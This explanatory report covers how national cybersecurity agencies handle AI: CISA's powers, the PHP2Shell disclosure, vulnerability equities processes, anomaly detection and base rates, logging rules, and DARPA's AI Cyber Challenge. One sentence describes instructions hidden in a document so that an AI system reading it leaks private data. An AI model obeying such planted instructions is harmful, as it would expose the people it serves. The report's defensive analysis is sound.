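# National cybersecurity agencies and AI security: finding vulnerabilities, monitoring networks, and working with developers and other governments

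## What national cybersecurity agencies do

A national cybersecurity agency is the part of a government that protects computer systems against intrusion, theft and sabotage. Its staff watch government networks, warn the public about attacks, help victims recover and publish advice on how to build and run software safely. Much of their work concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. The supplier repairs a flaw by issuing a corrected version, or patch, which everyone who runs the software must then install. A flaw that has no fix yet is called a zero-day.

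AI matters to this work because current models can find vulnerabilities in source code and write programs that exploit them. A government can use such a model to audit its own code, and an attacker can use one to look for flaws in the same code. An agency's legal powers determine what it can do about either use, and even agencies with similar names can have different powers.

### Powers to order and powers to advise

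The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a civilian agency inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It has one strong power, the binding operational directive, which DHS's *Binding Operational Directive 16-03* (2016) defines as "a compulsory direction to federal, executive branch, departments and agencies". CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives* page also lists a second kind of order, the emergency directive. Neither applies to national security systems or to certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, also protects military and intelligence systems. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 44*, the director of the White House budget office may revise or repeal a CISA directive that conflicts with that office's policies and standards.

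CISA can only advise military bodies, states and companies. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," the CISA official Chris Butera said in remarks reported by AFCEA, an association for military communications, but he hoped these organizations would follow the directives anyway. CISA's June 2026 directive on patching does not bind contractors, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), but agencies must review their contracts with the firms that run their systems. CISA also has fewer people to give advice, having lost many of its staff since early 2025.

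In the other four countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, the cybersecurity centre is part of the signals intelligence agency. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) belongs to GCHQ, Canada's centre to the Communications Security Establishment, Australia's to the Australian Signals Directorate, and New Zealand's NCSC to the Government Communications Security Bureau. These centres can draw on their agencies' secret knowledge of how foreign attackers work, and on the technical staff who gather it. Britain's NCSC has no equivalent of CISA's directives. It gives advice, while sector regulators enforce essential services' duties to manage vulnerabilities and report incidents, which Skadden's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) sets out. The centres' statements are likewise worded as advice. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from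 New Zealand's NCSC, urges company leaders to assess their risk and give their security staff authority and money. It also discloses that the centre has access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and France's National Cybersecurity Agency (ANSSI) are civilian authorities outside the intelligence services. The BSI answers to the interior ministry, sets minimum standards for federal bodies and can warn the public about specific products, as it did with Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2022. ANSSI works under the prime minister, and a 2013 law allows the prime minister to impose security rules on operators of vital services. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also places duties directly on companies. According to Skadden, it requires makers of digital products to fix vulnerabilities without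 delay and to notify regulators within 24 hours when attackers are actively exploiting one. Companies that sell software in Europe are therefore legally required to do some things that CISA could only recommend.

The bodies that test AI models are separate from national cybersecurity agencies. The US Commerce Department's centre for testing and setting standards for advanced AI (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute examine what models can do, including how well they can break into computers. They do not guard government networks or run the response to an attack. This separation is becoming less clear in the United States, because the NSA has taken a key role in the government's voluntary model-testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA's deputy director did not name the companies taking part.

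### The life of a vulnerability

Two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by WordPress, Drupal and a large share of websites, show the usual path and how it can go wrong. They became public in October 2026 under the nickname PHP2Shell.

After someone discovers a possible vulnerability, the maintainers who look after the software must validate it, which takes longer. The finder may have only a suspicious piece of code. The maintainers must then recreate the conditions in which it runs and determine whether an attacker could exploit the defect. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) argues that AI has sped up only part of this process. A model can quickly produce candidate exploits and suggested repairs, but maintainers must still check them and decide who may see the sensitive details. The paper's title presents PHP2Shell as an AI discovery. According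 to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, OpenAI drew on the PHP case for a five-stage plan for fixing AI-found flaws, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

Next the finder reports the flaw privately to the supplier, directly, through a programme that pays rewards, or through a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center. The finder commonly allows a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing details, as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains. The finder waits because, until a patch exists, a published description helps attackers more than it helps users. Since September 2021, China has required suppliers to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and has barred researchers from sharing details with any overseas organisation except the supplier. The ministry will therefore often know of a flaw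 well before users have a fix.

The flaw also needs a shared name, which comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public numbering system that the non-profit organisation MITRE runs with CISA funding. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* found that, of 2,099 vulnerabilities in Chinese firms' products published between October 2025 and September 2026, 94% had a CVE number. After a contracting failure in 2025 put the system in doubt, members of Congress planned an amendment to write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). The PHP flaws became CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity because an attacker could use them to run code on a remote server without logging in (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*).

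Large suppliers often release patches on a schedule, such as monthly for Microsoft and quarterly for Oracle. PHP's maintainers released four corrected versions on 21 October 2026, but technical details had already leaked, according to Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026). The leak removed the protection that private reporting is meant to give, so administrators had to install the fix while attackers used the details to try to build a working exploit.

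For several days it was unclear whether anyone had exploited two flaws in PHP. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security firms Sophos and Palo Alto Networks each announced successful exploitation and then withdrew the claim. By Sunday 25 October, several experts had found ways to exploit the flaws. The next day, CISA added both to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used, and gave federal civilian agencies until Thursday to patch them.

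CISA would not describe the attacks or the victims. A spokesperson referred Greig to the catalog's rules, which count failed attempts as "active exploitation". A KEV entry is therefore weak evidence that anyone has suffered a breach, though still a good reason to patch quickly. Alspach reported on 27 October that the mass exploitation many had feared had not happened. Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw, phpAfterShell, had reopened the same route of attack in late November, after the original flaw was patched.

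Few flaws go all the way from discovery to a fix, so the number of findings AI produces gives little indication of how many flaws have been fixed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with a restricted model. Patrick Garrity of the research firm VulnCheck could trace only 126 published CVE numbers to them, about one for every 180 findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The rest are not necessarily false alarms, because some findings will not have been disclosed yet and several may share one number, but the 23,000 still need to be checked. Garrity also found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general.

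At a July 2026 forum on using AI to find vulnerabilities, MITRE's Alec Summers described concern among the people who assign CVE numbers that AI tools were increasing the number of reports and changing how staff process them, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the forum.

### Three tasks

"AI security" can mean at least three different jobs for a national cybersecurity agency. CISA's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists them as using AI to improve defence, protecting AI systems from attack, and deterring the malicious use of AI against critical infrastructure such as power and water. The first three of the five lines of effort in CISA's November 2023 AI roadmap follow the same division. The other two cover cooperating with other bodies and hiring people who understand AI.

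When an agency uses AI for defence, its own analysts run a model over network records or source code. They can judge the model by the intrusions and flaws it finds and the hours they waste on false alarms.

Securing an AI system means protecting the model. A thief may want to copy its weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. An attacker may also hide instructions in a document so that an AI system reading it leaks private data. The agency depends on the developer to prevent these attacks, and the developer is usually a private company that CISA cannot command.

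Defending against attackers who use AI may not involve using AI. The Five Eyes statement published by New Zealand's NCSC warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. The first remedies it recommended were familiar measures, carried out sooner and with more authority behind them.

The same model can be involved in finding vulnerabilities, monitoring networks, and working with developers and other governments in the same week, so these tasks are easy to confuse. But success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, an agency may use a model to find hundreds of flaws in its own code even though the developer secures the model poorly.

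### To disclose a flaw or to keep it

GCHQ and the NSA both defend systems and break into them. An unreported vulnerability is valuable for breaking in because it works for as long as the supplier doesn't know about it. Telling the supplier protects every user of the product, including the people the agency wants to spy on, while keeping quiet leaves them all exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw or steals the agency's knowledge of it. Such a theft has happened. The US government lost control of classified hacking tools, and others used them in large attacks in 2017, as The Washington Times (2017) recalled when the White House first published its rules for deciding whether to disclose vulnerabilities.

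Those rules, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favour disclosing a flaw "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. An "equity" is an interest that some part of government has in the outcome. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other departments with a stake then say whether they want the flaw disclosed. If they cannot agree, a board drawn from across government votes. Each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

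Britain published its process for deciding whether to disclose vulnerabilities in November 2018. GCHQ and NCSC's *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process* (2018) states that "we do not disclose every vulnerability we find". A technical panel of specialists from the intelligence agencies considers each case first. If they disagree, the case goes to an Equity Board, whose chair usually comes from the NCSC, and it can then go to an oversight committee under the NCSC's chief executive. The starting position is to disclose, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* from IPCO, the office that inspects Britain's intelligence agencies. Officials may keep a flaw secret only for what IPCO's *The Equities Process* page calls "a clear and overriding national security benefit". They review each decision within twelve months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up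 about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, thought cyber defenders should belong to the same organisation as the spies. In remarks that appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, he argued that the intelligence agencies would keep looking for flaws whatever happened to the NCSC, and that an independent NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say over their handling. He also said that a flaw like the one behind WannaCry, the self-spreading ransomware of 2017, would "almost certainly" be reported to the supplier, according to the Bailiwick Express. Levy's argument is a good one for giving defenders a part in these decisions, but outsiders have little evidence of how often the defenders' view prevails. The NCSC does report serious flaws, including a major one to Microsoft that Lawfare discussed,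 but a list of disclosures doesn't show which flaws were kept secret.

Outside inspection of GCHQ's decisions about disclosing flaws helps somewhat. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner began overseeing the process at the request of GCHQ's director, at first without a statutory basis. Regulations provided one in December 2022, according to the Commissioner's office (IPCO). After two visits in 2019, inspectors found that GCHQ made careful decisions about individual flaws, but IPCO questioned how far it was considering the combined risk of all the flaws it had kept. The two allies also each exempt flaws that the other has shared, according to a comparison in SecurityWeek, so neither country's process considers those flaws for disclosure.

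Both sets of rules predate AI models that find vulnerabilities in bulk, and neither makes an exception for what such models find. The US charter covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, and the British process covers any vulnerability known to GCHQ, however GCHQ learned of it. In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026), the latter a White House cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama, argued that the American process needs to change to handle the large number of flaws that AI will find.

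AI models that find flaws are likely to put pressure on the existing rules in two ways. Reviewers weigh how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. If a model found it for the NSA, a rival with a similar model may well find it too, which strengthens the case for disclosure. Committees that review flaws one at a time will also struggle with thousands, which makes it harder to put off the inspectors' question about accumulated risk. Flaws that outsiders report to the NCSC, whether a person or a model found them, avoid this problem because the centre exempts them from the equities process and, as Townsend reported, promises to disclose them.

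## Machine learning in government network monitoring

Governments were using machine learning to watch networks before AI models could search code for vulnerabilities. In the United States, much of the data came from EINSTEIN, CISA's system of sensors that record traffic between federal civilian agencies and the internet. EINSTEIN began in 2004 by collecting summaries of traffic. Later versions also compared traffic with signatures, or patterns from known attacks, such as the address of a server hackers have used.

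A signature detects only attacks that someone has already seen. In 2020, EINSTEIN failed to detect Russian intruders who had entered federal networks through a corrupted update to SolarWinds software. Machine learning offered a way to look for traffic that differed from a network's usual pattern, whether or not anyone had seen the attack before.

### CISA's seven uses of AI in December 2024

Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. CISA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* page, updated on 16 December 2024, lists seven active uses. These do not include the agency's pilot on finding vulnerabilities.

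| Use | What the software does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EINSTEIN anomaly detection | Flags unusual traffic on federal civilian networks | In operation |
| Confidence scoring | Rates the reliability of shared threat information | In operation |
| Personal data detection | Flags names, addresses and similar details in shared threat information | In operation |
| CISAChat | Searches and summarises internal documents | Implementation |
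| CyberSentry anomaly detection | Flags unusual traffic on critical infrastructure networks | Initiation |
| Malware analysis | Helps analysts understand malicious code | Initiation |
| Tailored summaries | Drafts summaries of CISA publications | Initiation |

CISA's analysts process terabytes of log data from EINSTEIN's sensors every day. The software combines records that staff previously matched by hand and highlights anomalies for them to check. CyberSentry does similar work for critical infrastructure operators who choose to let CISA monitor their networks. CISA describes CyberSentry's machine learning in the present tense but lists it at the initiation stage, which suggests that the AI work had barely begun even though the monitoring programme was already running.

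Confidence scoring and personal data detection are both part of Automated Indicator Sharing, a service through which companies and governments exchange indicators of attack, such as malicious web addresses. The scoring tool is a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a score. One question is whether CISA's analysts have already seen or verified the indicator's details. Analysts use the score to decide which indicators to read first, and recipients get it along with the indicator.

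The personal data detector searches the notes people attach to their submissions. When it flags a possible name or address, an analyst confirms or rejects the flag and removes anything that should not be shared. The malware tool uses deep learning to help analysts take apart malicious code and find details such as the server an attacker uses to control it.

CISA published no accuracy figures for any of the seven entries. The count of seven depends on definitions, because CISA had merged two earlier threat-hunting entries into the EINSTEIN entry and left out projects that were still ideas or research. In January 2025, DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 15 entries for CISA.

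### How anomaly detection works

CISA says its EINSTEIN and CyberSentry tools use unsupervised machine learning, which means that nobody has labelled the training data as malicious or harmless. CISA does not say which algorithms they use.

For each connection, a sensor records the addresses of the two computers, the time, the duration and the amount of data sent each way. Software then uses these records to calculate measurements for each computer, such as how many new addresses it contacted in an hour or how much data it sent overnight.

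The model uses past measurements to estimate what is normal. Suppose a payroll server sends an average of 200 megabytes a night, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 50. If it sends 900 megabytes tonight, its score is (900 − 200) / 50 = 14, or 14 standard deviations above the average. Real systems combine many measurements, so they can flag a computer for an unusual combination even when each measurement looks ordinary.

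The software raises an alert when a score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms.

An analyst then looks at the alert. CISA's analysts have an interface that also shows the results of fixed rules and lets them query other data. For the payroll server, an analyst would want to know where the data went and which account sent it. The cause could be a new backup schedule or a theft, and the model's output doesn't distinguish between them because it only measures how unusual the traffic was. The analyst closes the alert, investigates further or warns the agency that owns the server.

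Anomaly detection can catch new kinds of attack, but it can also miss patient intruders. If an intruder was already active when the model learned the network's normal pattern, the intruder's traffic is part of that pattern. Other intruders avoid standing out by using the network's own administrative tools, which is known as living off the land. When CISA (2024) released joint guidance with Australia and other partners, it cited the growth of this technique as a reason for better logging. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that uses the technique, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years when CISA and its allies described the group in 2024.

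### An illustration of the base-rate problem

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In a hypothetical network, 100 of the 10 million daily connections are malicious. A detector that flags 90% of the malicious connections and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would produce 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false alarms a day.

The detector therefore raises 90 true alerts and misses 10 attacks. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, because 0.1% of 9,999,900 is roughly 10,000. The chance that any one alert is real is:

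90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

That is about one alert in 112. If each alert took five minutes to check, the day's alerts would take about 840 hours, or 105 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

Catching every attack would barely raise the share of alerts that are real, to 100 in 10,100. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps much more. At a rate of 0.01%, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and 8% of alerts would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless connections.

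Agencies can also add a second check. Suppose it keeps 80% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. Analysts would then have 72 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so 42% would be real. However, the second check would discard 18 attacks that the first one caught. This calculation holds only if the two checks make different mistakes, and two checks of the same log entry may well make the same ones.

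Real monitoring is somewhat easier than this because one intrusion can involve hundreds of connections, and analysts may only need to notice one. But an agency learns little from a supplier's claim that its product detects 90% of attacks unless the agency also knows the false-alarm rate and roughly how common attacks are.

### The 2024 audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, audited the two indicator-sharing tools. DHS's first AI inventory, in 2022, had 21 entries, and only these two were about cybersecurity. In July 2023, after several interviews and document requests, CISA staff told the auditors that the scoring tool was not AI. DHS's technology office had reviewed 79 proposed entries for the inventory but relied on each part of the department to judge whether its own software was AI.

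DHS officials defended the entry by saying that the executive order behind the inventories defined AI broadly. The scoring tool was still listed in December 2024, when CISA described its decision tree as "AI-driven". People can write a decision tree's rules themselves or have software derive them from data, and CISA's description fits either method. The dispute was partly about definitions, but it also showed that DHS had published a list of AI systems without checking that they were AI.

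GAO then assessed the personal data detector against 11 practices from its framework for responsible AI. CISA had fully adopted four and partly adopted five. It had not adopted the other two, which concerned the data used to develop the tool. CISA could not document where this data came from or whether it was reliable, because the staff involved were no longer available and the agency kept records for only three years. Officials thought the data might have included made-up names and Social Security numbers.

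The audit also reported that CISA staff at first checked every submission that might contain personal data, but could not keep up with the volume. CISA changed the rules so that staff reviewed a submission only if it appeared to contain more than one type of personal data. The change reduced false alarms, but a submission whose only personal data was a name would no longer reach a reviewer. GAO found one report of performance tests on the detector, and CISA had run those tests after putting the new version into service.

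CISA and DHS accepted all eight of the audit's recommendations, and GAO closed them as implemented between September 2024 and January 2025. Each part of DHS now has a manager responsible for the accuracy of its inventory entries. CISA wrote test procedures and a monitoring plan for the detector, and its analysts now have a dashboard for monthly checks on the number of detections, the false-detection rate and the delay before information goes out. The dashboard lets CISA see whether the detector is getting worse, but outsiders cannot tell because neither CISA nor GAO has published the false-detection rate.

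### The 2025 inventory and its revision

In February 2025 DHS's inspector general found that the department had also initially left 66 AI uses out of its inventories, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). DHS published its 2025 inventory on 28 January 2026, listing 238 uses, 86 of them in law enforcement. The number of active uses had grown by nearly 37% since July 2025, and FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) attributed much of the growth to Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

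AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from government data, lists 3,611 AI uses across 41 federal agencies, with 53 of them (1.5%) under cybersecurity.

The true number is probably much higher. The White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) does not require agencies to list each use of off-the-shelf commercial AI separately. Many agencies get their AI for cyber defence built into commercial products, according to OMB's *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Defense* (2026), an account of a meeting that March. An agency could therefore depend on machine learning for most of its monitoring and have no separate inventory entry for it.

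DHS revised its AI inventory in July 2026, months after an April deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had changed the status of some tools, retired four and deleted another without explanation. These changes concerned immigration, border, coast guard and airport security tools, but they are a reason to be cautious about the deployment stages DHS lists for any of its AI. One immigration translation tool had been in use for about a year before the inventory listed it as deployed.

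CISA planned to use AI for more than monitoring. Its chief information officer, Bob Costello, said in CDO Magazine's *CISA to Broaden AI Deployment for Faster Cyber Defense* (2025) that the agency had started with office tasks and document summaries. It now wanted to speed up penetration testing, in which staff try to break into a system to find its weaknesses, and to try automated patching on low-risk systems.

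### New rules for logs

A model can flag a connection only if it was recorded. Participants at the March 2026 meeting said that agencies vary in how well they handle basics, such as knowing which devices they own, and that this limited what AI tools could do for them. Participants also expected the data to stay spread across agencies, so the tools would have to work without a central data store.

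The US government tried to improve its logs after SolarWinds. OMB's *M-21-31* (2021) set four tiers for agencies' logging, from "not effective" to "advanced". GAO later found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline for the top tier, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026).

OMB's director, Russell Vought, replaced those rules with memorandum M-26-14 on 22 May 2026. Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, argued that most agencies could neither manage nor afford to keep vast quantities of logs that had no clear use. Agencies must now be able to search their logs immediately for six months and retrieve them for a year. The 2021 rules had required twelve months of active storage and another eighteen in cold storage. Shorter retention saves money, but a year of logs would not cover the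 start of an intrusion as long as Volt Typhoon's. CyberScoop (2026) reported that at least one analyst feared the new memorandum would have harmful results.

The memorandum also sets maturity levels, with deadlines counted from the publication of CISA's technical guide, the Logging Reference Architecture. CISA (2026) released the guide on 20 August, and agencies' logging plans were due on 18 November.

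| Level | Deadline | Devices with usable logs | Required logging that produces alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Initial | 18 December 2026 | At least 50% | Under 50% |
| 2, Intermediate | 16 February 2027 | At least 80% | 50–70% |
| 3, Advanced | 6 July 2027 | At least 90% | At least 70% |
| 4, Optimal | None | At least 95% | At least 95% |

The memorandum mentions machine learning only at Level 4, as an example of the advanced techniques agencies could use to tune their alerts. Agencies have no deadline for reaching that level. The memorandum is inconsistent about how long logs must stay searchable. Its minimum requirement is six months, but Level 3 requires only three months, and Level 4 requires six.

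Agencies report the percentage of their systems at each level. Agencies must evaluate and tune their alerts to reach Level 2, but Vought did not ask them to report how many attacks they detect or how many alerts are false. An agency could reach Level 3 while its analysts spend nearly all their time on false alarms.

CISA's guide sets limits on the use of AI. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), agencies should treat a model's output as derived data and keep the original record. If a model labels a login as suspicious, for example, an investigator must be able to examine the login itself and challenge the label. People should also review any action with serious operational, legal or privacy consequences.

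### Canada's sensors and the missing error rates

Canada's cyber centre protects federal systems with sensors on networks, in cloud services and on individual computers. A sensor on a computer can identify which program opened a connection and often detect activity that encryption would hide from a network sensor like EINSTEIN's. This gives analysts more evidence for deciding whether an alert is real.

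The Government of Canada's *Event Logging Guidance* covers many of the same subjects as M-26-14, including accurate timestamps and record retention. It also lists honeypots, decoy systems that no legitimate user has a reason to visit. Honeypots partly avoid the base-rate problem because a much larger share of the connections to them is hostile, but they only detect intruders who happen to connect to them.

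Both countries publish counts of blocked activity. *CISA's 2025 Year in Review* reported 2.62 billion malicious connections blocked on federal civilian networks and 371 million within critical infrastructure. The Canadian centre's parent agency reported that its automated defences had blocked about 6.3 billion malicious actions a day in the year to March 2023. That is more than 800 times CISA's total for federal networks over a full year. Canada's government is very unlikely to face 800 times as many attacks, so the two agencies are almost certainly counting different things. For example, a single automated scan could count as one event or as thousands.

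Calculating a detection rate from either count would also require an estimate of the attacks that got through. The counts do not show how much harmless traffic the defences blocked by mistake. No national cybersecurity agency appears to have published a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for its machine-learning network monitoring. The nearest figure for EINSTEIN comes from GAO auditors, who in 2016 compared its signatures with 489 known vulnerabilities in common software and found some coverage for 29 of them, or about 6%. That comparison did not measure how well the later anomaly detection works.

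Agencies could measure these rates by running harmless imitation attacks to see how many the software flags, and by counting the false alerts that analysts already identify when they close them. They have some reason to keep detailed results secret, since an attacker could use them to choose a method that the sensors tend to miss. An overall false-alarm rate would help an attacker much less. CISA could consider publishing one as it carries out its new strategy, which sets a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities and reporting progress (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

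## The first tests of AI for finding vulnerabilities, 2023 to 2025

Network monitoring can catch attackers only once they are active. In October 2023 President Biden ordered two departments to test whether AI could find vulnerabilities before attackers used them.

### Executive Order 14110 and CISA's roadmap

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safety and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.3(b) (Code of Federal Regulations, *Executive Order 14110*, 2024) required the Secretary of Defense and the Secretary of Homeland Security each to complete an "operational pilot project" within 180 days, by 27 April 2024. The Secretary of Defense was responsible for national security systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for other government systems. The pilots had to use AI, such as large language models, to help find and fix vulnerabilities in critical government software, systems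 and networks. Large language models are the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they can also read and write computer code.

Both secretaries then had until 26 July 2024 to report to the president's national security adviser on any vulnerabilities found and fixed with AI, and on any lessons about using it well.

CISA ran the pilot for Homeland Security. It placed this work under the first of five lines of effort in its AI roadmap, published two weeks after the order (CISA, 2023).

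| Line of effort | Example of planned work | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI responsibly in CISA's own work | Test AI for finding vulnerabilities in government software | More responsible uses of AI tools |
| Assure AI systems | Write guidance on buying, building and running secure AI | More adherence to CISA's guidance |
| Protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI | Share information about AI-driven threats | Number of publications and engagements |
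| Work with other agencies, other governments and the public | Write joint guidance on AI security | Share of guidance written with partners |
| Expand AI expertise | Recruit and train staff | More AI expertise among staff |

Most of these measures count activity. CISA could have met the first by adopting many AI tools that found nothing. It acknowledged that good measures of effectiveness were hard to choose and promised more specific ones in its annual operating plans.

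President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, after both departments had reported.

### CISA's pilot

From late 2023 to early 2024, CISA examined whether vulnerability detection products that used AI were more effective than products that did not. It described the work in a short fact sheet, *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*. CISA set four rules for the pilot's scope:

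- The task had to have a clear and testable definition of accuracy.
- The AI had to form part of a service that CISA already offered.
- The main focus had to be newer kinds of AI product, such as those using large language models.
- The products had to be available by 31 December 2023.

CISA's staff tried the products in two settings: security assessments of federal partners' networks, and tests in a controlled environment.

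They found that AI was most useful as an addition to existing tools, not as a replacement for them. In some cases analysts needed substantial time to learn the new products, and the improvement "may be negligible". In some cases the AI tools also behaved unpredictably, in ways that staff found difficult to troubleshoot. Burgan's summary in the trade publication MeriTalk left out "in some cases", which made these findings sound more general than they were.

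CISA's fact sheet gives no detection rates, product names or sample sizes. It also describes no vulnerabilities that the pilot found or fixed, although the executive order required the report to the White House to describe them. The rule about a testable definition of accuracy suggests that CISA could have calculated some rates. Even less is known about the Defense Department's pilot. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) confirmed that both departments had reported their findings but gave no results for either.

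The pilot therefore shows only that CISA's staff saw no reason to replace their existing tools with the AI products they had tried, though they thought AI could improve on those tools in some areas. Outsiders cannot tell how many more flaws the AI products found, or whether one bad product caused most of the problems. They also cannot repeat the test with newer products and compare the results.

### Older tools and what a language model adds

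Security staff had three main kinds of automated tool before language models. One of these, the vulnerability scanner, checks the software versions and settings on a network against a list of known flaws. It is quick, but it misses any flaw not on the list.

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. For example, it can trace the text a user types into a web form until the program puts it into a database command, and warn if nothing removes dangerous characters on the way. It can cover a whole program, but many of its warnings are false because the path it traces may never occur in practice.

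Fuzzing runs a program repeatedly on altered inputs and records the ones that make it crash. Modern fuzzers keep inputs that reach new parts of the code and alter those further. A crash is strong evidence of a bug because a developer can reproduce it. But a fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that feeds inputs to the code under test, and it works poorly when an input must meet strict conditions.

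Suppose a program reads only files that begin with a particular four-byte sequence. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible sequences. At 1,000 random guesses a second, a fuzzer would take about 50 days on average to get past this check. Fuzzers have shortcuts for such simple checks, but these shortcuts often fail when the program decompresses or decodes the input before checking it.

A language model can use a program's source code to work out what input the program expects, then write a short script to produce it. It can also compare two versions of a program and concentrate on the lines that changed. Its main weakness is that it can convincingly describe a flaw that does not exist. Running the program on the model's input is a good check because it shows whether the program misbehaves.

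Models can also help sort warnings from static analysis, although early results were mixed. In the 2025 contest described below, the organisers sent out 13 such warnings, eight of them valid. Two of the systems that relied mainly on a model's judgement got ten and nine right, compared with the eight they would have got by calling every warning valid.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025.

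In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final using the organisers' records and the teams' code. Several of these researchers had competed, some on the winning team, but they had access to material that no outsider had. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Trail of Bits (2025), the runner-up, reported that the rules strictly prohibited human interaction. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the winning system, the systems had no internet access beyond approved language models and the resources they needed to build software.

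The organisers planted 63 flaws in real software, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java programs. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, imitating old ones, so that a model could not recall the answer from its training data. Some tasks covered a whole program, and others only a recent change to one.

A team earned up to two points for proving a flaw with an input that triggered it, and up to six for a patch. It could earn up to seven more for correctly linking its findings about the same flaw, or lose as many for a wrong link. Late submissions earned as little as half the points, and teams with many wrong answers lost part of their score. The organisers based the scoring on how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste.

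The table combines figures from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) with figures that Andrew Carney, the programme's manager, presented in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
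| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws in the final, so early accounts such as Cybersecurity Dive's give lower success rates: 77% for finding flaws and 61% for patching them. In its corrected announcement, DARPA also says in one place that teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but they patched 43 of 54, or 80%.

The tasks, budgets and rules all changed after the semifinal, so the improvement since then cannot be attributed to technical progress alone. In the semifinal, for example, a team had to submit its own proof of a flaw before it could earn points for a patch. The 54 flaws are the combined total for seven systems. The winner, Team Atlanta, submitted 43 correct proofs, more than any other team.

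To see how much of this required language models, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same flaws for up to six hours per harness. Over three runs, it found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often had to follow complicated formats. The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 15 of them in tasks about recent changes. Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of this advantage, which is plausible, but they did not rerun the systems without the models.

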